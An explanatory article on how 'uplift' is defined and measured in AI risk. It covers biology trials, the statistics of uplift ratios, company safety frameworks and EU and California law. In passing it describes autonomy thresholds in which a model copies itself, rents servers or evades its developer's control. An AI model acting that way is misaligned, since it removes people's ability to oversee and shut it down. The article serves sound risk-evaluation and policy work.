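# The uplift concept in AI risk: from biological misuse to cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy

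## What does uplift mean, and what was it designed to measure?

Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases a person's or group's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers developed the concept to study the risk of biological weapons, because they feared that a chatbot might coach an untrained person through work that had always required a trained biologist. AI companies have since written uplift into their safety policies, and people now also use the term when discussing hacking, propaganda and AI systems that act on their own.

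*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift as the additional harm a user can do with a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) compared with conventional tools. A model that recites the life cycle of a virus gives no uplift to someone who could have read it in a textbook. Uplift may be much greater from a model that has less information about virology but can help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. Uplift is therefore a measure of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with libraries and search engines. Marginal risk can be small even where the total risk is large.

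### The four parts of an uplift claim

A claim that a model "provides uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies a threat actor, a goal, a baseline and an outcome. The threat actor is the person or group who might carry out the attack, described by skill, resources and aims. The goal is the harm this actor intends. In an uplift study, researchers assign this goal to participants and do not examine how many people have such goals or whether talking to a chatbot could create one. The baseline is whatever the actor could use without the model, usually a search engine and the open literature. The outcome is what the researchers measure, such as marks for a written plan, completion of a piece of laboratory work or the number of days it took.

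Changing any of these changes the measured uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift is poorly defined without a written threat model, which states who the attacker is, what he wants and what he has to work with. If the attacker is a lone amateur who wants to cause a public disturbance, it may be enough to record whether volunteers can finish a procedure at all with poor supplies. If he wants to harm particular people, how much the volunteers produce matters more.

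Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights add a decision rule to the list. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) want the study team to decide in advance how large an effect must be to count as material. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They also define a "non-expert" in biology as someone who has passed at least one college life sciences course but has not completed a degree in the field, a much narrower group than "the public".

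### Public information and tacit knowledge

Biology needed a comparative measure because older methods of controlling weapons work poorly for it. Governments can keep nuclear weapons scarce by guarding fissile material, but biological agents occur in nature and reproduce. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that the equipment for working with them is common and affordable on a modest budget. Much of the written knowledge is also public. If secrecy and scarce materials do not explain why so few people have made biological weapons, the most likely remaining explanation is that the work takes skill, and the question about AI is whether it can supply that skill.

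The missing ingredient is usually called tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) arrange these skills on a scale of difficulty. Manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work are at the easy end, and a beginner picks them up in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Working out why an experiment failed when no manual describes the failure is at the hard end, and takes years to learn. The three, who write for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think policymakers rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers, since the simplest routes to harm require only skills at the easy end. They cite the many thousands of students who learn basic laboratory skills every year. However, those students mostly learn with a teacher in the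 room, and an attacker working in secret would not have one.

A chatbot might fill some of that gap, because a beginner can tell it what went wrong and ask what to try next, which isn't possible with a textbook. But it cannot buy materials or do the lab work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an association of the leading AI companies, acknowledges that help with information may not be enough to get anyone past those practical obstacles. For the same reason, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous ability in biology will appear along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear threshold.

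### A worked case: the 2025 laboratory trial

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without AI on the same task. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran one with 153 novices over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it as the largest of its kind. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76, the control group, had only the internet, with every known AI tool blocked.

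Participants in both groups worked without a teacher or instructions on five tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of objectives. The team had registered the primary outcome in advance as completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed all three.

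There are two simple ways to express such a result. The first is the uplift ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend as the standard measure and write as U:

U = (success rate with AI) ÷ (success rate without AI) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

The other is the plain difference in percentage points:

5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 points

A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0, means that AI changed nothing. Otherwise, the two measures can give very different impressions. If a model raises the success rate at some task from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, U is 10, but the difference is only 0.9 percentage points. If another model raises the rate from 40% to 60%, U is only 1.5, but twenty more people succeed out of every hundred who try. Anyone estimating additional attacks needs the difference, to multiply by the number of people attempting them. The ratio is more useful for comparing tasks scored on different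 scales, though doubling a plan's score does not mean doubling its chance of working.

The ratio also has no finite value when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible for a task that no novice could do unaided, but it could mislead in a small trial. If the true success rate without AI were 10%, a control group of ten would produce no successes about a third of the time.

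An "uplift" of 0.79 describes a lower success rate, and some methodologists avoid the word because it presumes improvement. The statistician's term, *treatment effect*, allows for help, harm or no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this objection to *uplift* and adds that organisations use the word in contradictory ways. RAND, an American policy research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI. Britain's AI Security Institute reserves it for gains by bad actors, and OpenAI has at times used it for the improvement of one model over its predecessor, with no human in the comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, defines it as the ability of AI systems to do research tasks faster and with less human expertise, which also leaves out the person who is supposed to gain. The word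 is too well established to drop, so interpreting an uplift figure requires knowing what was compared.

### Why a null result is not proof of safety

The laboratory trial does not show whether AI helped novices, because only about 6% of participants finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that, at that rate, one or two lucky people can change the result. One more success in the AI group would have raised U to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

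The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the completion rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to back any claim of safety with an equivalence test, which means stating in advance the smallest effect that would cause concern, then checking whether the data rule out effects that large. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold uplift, which the interval from the laboratory trial excludes, though it does not exclude a doubling. Fivefold also looks like a lenient limit here, since five times 6.6% would mean that a third of untrained people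 completed the sequence.

Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered, but it still suggests that the models were of some use.

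In an account published by METR (2026), an evaluator of AI models, one of the trial's senior authors calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that four new frontier models came out during the experiment. The author also thinks trials of this kind may understate what a model can do, because they measure the model together with the participants' skill in using it, and because outsiders can take months to build good tools on top of a new model. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and the trial did not test whether AI helps with either.

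### Desk trials and laboratory trials

In most uplift studies in biology, participants have written plans or answered questions rather than done laboratory work. In an early RAND study, published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, the study had 15 teams, used models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). The same year, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials are now of historical interest because the models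 are several generations old, but they set the design that later studies followed, in which internet access is the baseline and experts grade the work.

By 2025 the desk results had changed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had eight to ten people and up to two days to work, that the model was a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The margin of error is wide because the groups were so small, and the ratio compares scores for written plans. Anthropic still tightened its protections for the model as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently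 rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

The broadest desk study is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). (*In silico* means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models at once, while others had only the internet. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio, which is higher here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, so U is nearer 3.4. This is still a large effect, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

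One exception in that study shows how much rests on the baseline. In a long virology exercise the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, no real difference. Everyone in that exercise had received the key scientific paper at the outset. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what AI could have contributed, which was finding the paper. (They also left part of the instructions out by mistake, so the exercise is weak evidence either way.)

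Before the 153-person trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no bench experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people in the AI group completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one in the other group. This is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in four. The table compares these results.

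| Study and outcome | With AI | Without AI | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: whole procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 | +40 points |
| Hong and colleagues: three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues: cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | +13.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy across all tests | about 17% | about 5% | about 3.4 | about +12 points |
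| Zhang and colleagues: virology troubleshooting questions | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |

Zhang's and Hong's teams used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences in the tasks must account for most of the gap between their results.

Part of the answer is that lab work depends on tacit physical skills. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People learn such skills by watching others, so the internet baseline is already strong, and a chatbot that answers mostly in text adds little. Another part is that the chance of completing a series of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one, so a single hard step can keep the total near zero however much AI helps with the rest. A written test that scores each question separately will not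 reveal this bottleneck.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the AI gave bad advice and novices could not tell. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and notebooks from the 153-person trial. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group got far enough to request materials, but only 29 took a plan to the bench that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many failures that looked like poor lab technique had therefore begun with a planning mistake that a better model might have prevented. The 41% probably overstates novices’ ability somewhat, because people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the finding weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that text can never make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues add that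 models from 2026 no longer make several of the same errors, and they expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

Novices may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though the models could have given feedback on one. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in desk-based tasks, where AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Heavier use would not necessarily have helped, since people in the laboratory trial who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less.

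A model can give excellent answers without providing uplift, even when the task is only to write a plan. In the Amazon study, experts graded attack plans in all four CBRN domains without knowing which came from AI-assisted participants. Some of the model's instructions received ratings equal to an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

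### Novices and experts

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns beginners. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, although several also had thresholds for people with doctorates.

Critics think novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure first. When a model improves at biology, they argue, experts benefit before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time a chatbot can help a beginner complete dangerous laboratory work, people with partial training will have been using it for some time to get past the steps that had stopped them. A policy that waits for novice uplift would therefore act late. The historical cases support this argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees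 in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

The best reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by one percentage point, it would add three successful attackers, while raising the experts' chance by thirty points would add 0.06. On these assumptions, a barely measurable uplift for novices matters more than a large one for experts.

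The assumptions are crude because they give experts and everyone else the same rate of murderous intent and treat every success as equally deadly, though an expert could probably do far more damage. Known cases are also a biased sample, because incompetent plotters often fail before anyone hears of them. But the reply is about how much harm to expect once novices gain real ability, while the critics' point is about where the warning will show up first. The critics seem to be right about that in principle, but the evidence is thin. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the difference was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues had no group of experts with AI, so their study cannot show who gains more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the benefit from AI, but their participants had hardly any such experience.

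Uplift is also hard to measure in experts. An expert who already succeeds 80% of the time cannot show a U above 1.25, however useful the model is, so trials need tasks that experts often fail without AI. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does matched tasks with and without AI and serves as their own control. METR wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now, but warns that they will be substantially harder to run than the novice trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

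Anthropic has begun to measure uplift in desk-based tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology protocol with the model as with the internet alone. In Anthropic's 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

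## How did uplift spread from biology to other risks?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) applied the reasoning behind uplift to hacking without using the word. It graded models from low to critical on each of four dangers (cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy). A model reached the medium level in cybersecurity if it made the people running a cyberattack much more productive at key tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack or staying undetected inside a network. As an example of a large enough gain, OpenAI gave cutting the time needed by more than half.

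This is effectively an uplift threshold, with an actor (the operator), a set of tasks, an implied baseline (the same operator without the model) and a number. The threshold is met when an operator who needs ten hours for a task alone needs less than five with the model. Most of the biology trials measured success or accuracy, whereas time saved is a suitable measure for attackers who already succeed and want to succeed more often. But time saved on a task is a poor measure of the effect on a whole operation unless the model speeds up most of the work. Halving the time for a task that takes up 40% of an operation shortens the total by only a fifth.

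OpenAI's reason for the threshold also resembles the argument from biology. It wrote that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience, so a model that could replace or speed up a professional would increase the number or quality of attacks. In the CBRN part of the same document, OpenAI listed tacit knowledge among the things a model might supply. Both passages rest on the idea that attacks are rare because few people have the skill to carry them out. One can reasonably infer that the biological argument shaped the cyber one, though OpenAI did not say so.

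OpenAI's cyber scale compared people with and without AI only below the high level. To reach the high level, a model had to develop attacks on well-defended targets, or carry out a detailed attack plan from start to finish, without human intervention. At the critical level, it had to do this for every kind of software, or devise a new attack strategy given only a goal. Under OpenAI's rules, only a rating above medium after safeguards blocked a model's release, so meeting the time-saved threshold could not block it by itself. In biology, by contrast, a model could reach the high level by helping a person with introductory training.

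OpenAI had no uplift test for persuasion or autonomy. It compared a model's persuasive power with human benchmarks, from a low-quality article to a person able to sway a whole country. For autonomy, it listed things a model might do, such as renting a server or surviving and copying itself with minimal instruction.

### The British intelligence usage

The word "uplift" itself entered official writing about AI and cyberattacks five weeks later, apparently by a different route. On 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which forecast the "capability uplift" that AI would give attackers over two years. It sorted attackers into three classes, from highly capable states down to opportunistic criminals and hacktivists. For each class, it judged the likely gain at different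 stages of an attack, including reconnaissance, phishing and writing malware, and noted where the gain was from a low base.

This was an intelligence assessment, with no control group and no measured baseline. Analysts expressed their judgements in standard terms such as "almost certainly" and "realistic possibility", each of which stands for a range of probability. They also described each class of attacker by intent and capability, as intelligence services have long done with adversaries. Analysts who work this way need a word for a change in capability, and "uplift" is an everyday word for an increase in British government. For example, the Home Office's drive to recruit 20,000 police officers, which began in 2019, was called the Police Uplift Programme.

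The cyber usage therefore probably arose separately, at least in Britain. The assessment's vocabulary and method suggest this, though the centre did not explain its choice of word. Biosecurity researchers worried mainly about novices, while the British analysts considered everyone from novices to the best-resourced states, so from the beginning "uplift" in cybersecurity could also refer to an expert's gain.

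### Google's changing labels

The two usages seem to have come together in company policies, and successive versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) show how. Version 1.0, published on 17 May 2024, labelled its capability thresholds for biology and for amateur hackers "enablement", while other thresholds described an AI system acting alone. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, widened biology to CBRN, replaced "enablement" with "uplift" in both domains, and added an uplift level for AI research. At that time, the cyber threshold specified a reduction of at least tenfold in the overall cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack.

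By version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, Google had dropped the number and limited the word "uplift" to CBRN and cyber threats. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in Google's reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber threshold also requires enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, but it doesn't specify an actor. A new, lower CBRN level, also defined by uplift, covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

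For manipulation, Google has a threshold it calls exploratory: whether a model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. As in the older idea of uplift, Google counts only the harm that a model adds, because a footnote sets the baseline for every misuse threshold as a world without generative AI. However, the manipulation definition doesn't include a human operator whose performance could improve.

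One of Google's thresholds for AI research applies when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other applies when a model can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google doesn't explain why it dropped the word "uplift" here, but a likely reason is that the word had come to imply a malicious user, whereas the users here are the company's own researchers.

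The choice of actor can affect how strongly a company protects its models from theft. Google recommends only moderate protection for models that cross the CBRN threshold, partly because the actors who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it. A company that expected well-funded states to gain the most could not use that argument.

### From time saved to bottlenecks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised on 15 April 2025, sets the High threshold in biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. *Counterfactual* means compared with what would have happened otherwise, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is the most complete uplift threshold in any of the company's policies because it includes an actor, a goal and a dated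 baseline, although "meaningful" has no number.

OpenAI's newer cyber threshold no longer includes the example of a twofold time saving. A model now reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to expanding cyber operations. The two examples are automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. In 2023, OpenAI left flaw discovery out of its lowest level because it thought the harm came from turning a flaw into an attack and using it. The newer threshold doesn't specify a baseline year or an actor.

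The criteria for the Critical level depend even less on a human user. In biology, a model can qualify by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which is still uplift, or by using laboratory equipment to complete the whole production process without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies only if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or plan and execute a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in the same revision.

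Another part of the policy still uses the comparative idea. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it passes five tests, one of which is that the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. Uplift in this broad sense therefore helps decide which categories OpenAI tracks, even where the threshold within a category describes a model acting alone.

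The word "uplift" first appeared in OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026. To reach the middle tier for cyberattack in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This phrase adds an actor to the test, but the language about bottlenecks that follows it is almost identical to the 2025 version. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May, it said the document was meant to show compliance with new laws and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

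In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI has since applied the existing rules to Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) still uses the categories and levels of the 2025 version, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet replaced it.

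The table compares the main thresholds in the two companies' policies.

| Domain and policy | Actor | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN: Google, version 3.1 | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Uplift in reference scenarios that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful counterfactual assistance in creating a known threat |
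| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | None stated | Expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or model completes the process without human intervention |
| Cyber: Google, version 3.1 | None stated | No generative AI | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | None stated | "Existing" bottlenecks, no year | Model removes bottlenecks to expanding operations |
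| Cyber: OpenAI, 2026 middle tier | Small organisations | "Existing" bottlenecks, no year | Substantial capability uplift through removal of the same bottlenecks |
| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | The model itself | None stated | New attacks on well-defended systems without human intervention |
| Manipulation: Google, exploratory | None stated | No generative AI | Systematic, substantial change in beliefs and behaviour that adds expected harm at severe scale |
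| Manipulation: OpenAI, exploratory | None stated | None stated | No threshold; reliance on monitoring after release |
| AI research: Google, acceleration | None stated | Historical rates of progress | Substantially faster AI progress |
| AI research: OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Same effect as giving each a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |

OpenAI's threshold for AI research specifies an actor, a baseline and a gain, just as an uplift claim does, but it doesn't involve misuse. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology through either human uplift or full automation. A company can therefore measure uplift without calling it that. There may also be little that a human uplift study could test in a policy that uses the term.

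### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several policies appeared in the weeks before that deadline.

Amazon's framework sets its CBRN threshold at "material uplift", the phrase critics most often have in mind when they object to vague thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, by providing help beyond other publicly available research or tools. The cybersecurity threshold covers help for a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. For AI research, the threshold is instead full automation, meaning a model that can replace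 human researchers.

Microsoft's framework likewise refers to "significant capability uplift" for actors seeking CBRN weapons or planning highly disruptive cyberattacks, and defines advanced autonomy by the expert-level tasks a model can complete alone. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. It treated significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario as high risk, but reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry the scenario out. This is a much stricter test, because a model could make an attack ten times as likely to succeed without being the only way to carry it out.

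In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, one reason a model could need stronger protection was that it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a baseline without language models. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use CBRN weapons. A higher threshold covered uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic tested models for cyberattack ability but set no formal threshold for it. It defined its AI research thresholds by automation and acceleration. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but kept much the same test for whether a model could help people with basic training to make known chemical and biological weapons.

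All six companies apply some version of uplift to weapons that a person would use. Most also apply it to hacking, but none currently uses the word in its main threshold for AI research.

### Thresholds without numbers

These policies rely on words such as "material", "meaningful" and "sufficient", and the companies do not say how much uplift those words stand for. Numbers have become scarcer over time, as later versions dropped OpenAI's twofold time saving and Google's tenfold cost reduction. Google added a glossary in version 3.1 that defines more than twenty terms but not "uplift". OpenAI describes its 2026 CBRN tiers as a system that "quantifies" capabilities against uplift metrics, but the tiers consist entirely of verbal descriptions.

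The companies have defined harm more precisely. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2026 framework, which has to satisfy regulators, uses a far lower limit of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. Both documents use the same biology threshold for novices. This may be defensible, because a known biological weapon could exceed either limit. But the amount of help that counts as "meaningful" should depend on how much harm a company is trying to prevent, and here it apparently does not.

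*AI Lab Watch*, a newsletter that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, made a related complaint about the 2025 policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It objects mainly that OpenAI commits to little on safeguards, because the company does not state how confident it must be that they work. A vague capability threshold makes this worse. If a company quantifies neither the uplift that triggers safeguards nor how strong those safeguards must be, outsiders have little basis for disputing its decision to release a model.

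Google's phrase "additional expected harm" suggests where a number could come from. In a simple version of the calculation,

additional expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm done by a successful attack. If 20 people tried, the model raised their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success killed 10,000 people, it would add 4,000 expected deaths. Uplift studies provide evidence only about p₀ and p₁, and usually for a substitute task. A model might also tempt more people to try, or make each attack deadlier, in which case N and H would change as well. Google gives no values for any of these quantities.

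Companies have good reasons not to write a fixed ratio into a policy. The same ratio can mean very different numbers of extra attacks, and small trials cannot measure it precisely. A company that promised to act at twofold uplift might also feel entitled to ignore a result of 1.9. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI describes its decisions as a holistic judgement, and notes that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

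These points weaken the case for a universal number, but they do not justify having no number. Under the decision rule that Gupta and colleagues proposed, the number could vary with the threat but would have to be set before anyone saw the result. The underlying dispute is about who exercises judgement. People who trust the companies' internal reviewers, or expect outside evaluators to check their work, can accept vague thresholds more easily than people who think commercial pressure will determine the outcome of close cases.

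### Uplift in law

Lawmakers have adopted much of the uplift concept but rarely use the term. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that these developers must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Code uses almost the same formula for CBRN and cyber offence. A model creates risk by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. OpenAI repeats this formula in its 2026 framework. It usefully divides uplift into two parts, since AI might allow more people to attack or allow existing attackers to do more damage. The Code describes the other two risks differently. Manipulation concerns the strategic distortion of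 human behaviour, and loss of control concerns people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

The Code lists human uplift studies among possible evaluation methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The list is open-ended, and a developer does not have to run an uplift study. Developers can use the method for all four risks, although its application is obvious only where a person uses the model to do something.

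California separates help from independent action more sharply. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

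- by providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons clause is about helping a person. Its standard is absolute, the level of an expert, and not a measure of how much better the person performs. But the Act excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion works as a baseline close to Google's, which is a world without generative AI.

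On its face, California's definition of catastrophic risk covers human uplift for CBRN weapons but not for hacking, the field to which companies most readily extended the term. Under the cyber clause, the risk can count as catastrophic if a model attacks a power grid with no meaningful supervision. If the model instead coaches a criminal who makes the decisions in the same attack, the conduct does not seem to fit any of the definition's three clauses, however much uplift the criminal received. This is a reading of the text, not a court's ruling, and lawyers could argue over how much supervision is "meaningful".

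OpenAI had to fit the European and Californian rules into one document. It used Europe's four categories and put California's list of crimes committed by an unsupervised model in the loss of control category. Its cyber category is broader than California's definition because the European rules require it to cover help for attackers as well as automated attacks.

### Why the word travelled

No company has explained why it chose "uplift", so any account of how the term spread is partly inference. The best-documented cause is that companies read and copied one another's policies. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged the Responsible Scaling Policies, METR's proposed model for safety commitments. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its five tests for tracking a risk. Google cites Anthropic, OpenAI,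 METR and the Frontier Model Forum as contributors to the wider discussion behind its framework. The companies also shared a deadline in early 2025, which gave those writing their first policy good reason to start from an existing one.

Shared staff probably helped the concept spread. OpenAI's 2023 framework made one Preparedness team responsible for research and evaluations across all its risk categories, and a single advisory group reviewed the results. People who had just learned to ask how much a model adds to a novice's ability in biology would naturally ask the same about a hacker. The framework does not describe staff applying the idea from one area to another, but its biology and cyber sections contain similar arguments about scarce skill, which fits this explanation.

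Companies also needed thresholds that executives could compare across domains. A rule such as "do not release a model above this level" is easier to defend if the level means roughly the same danger in every domain. Added harm relative to a baseline offers a common unit, at least in principle. Raw test scores do not, because nobody knows how many correct answers about viruses equal one successful hacking exercise. Google's CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds all end with the same words about additional expected harm.

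The measure common to these risks requires only a comparison between the world with a model and the world without it. "Uplift" also implies a person whom the model makes more capable, and the policies mostly drop the word when there is no such person or when that person is one of the company's own employees. Cybersecurity is harder to classify because a model can either assist a hacker or replace one, and OpenAI's 2026 middle tier uses the phrase "capability uplift" for both.

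## How much does AI help human attackers in cyberspace?

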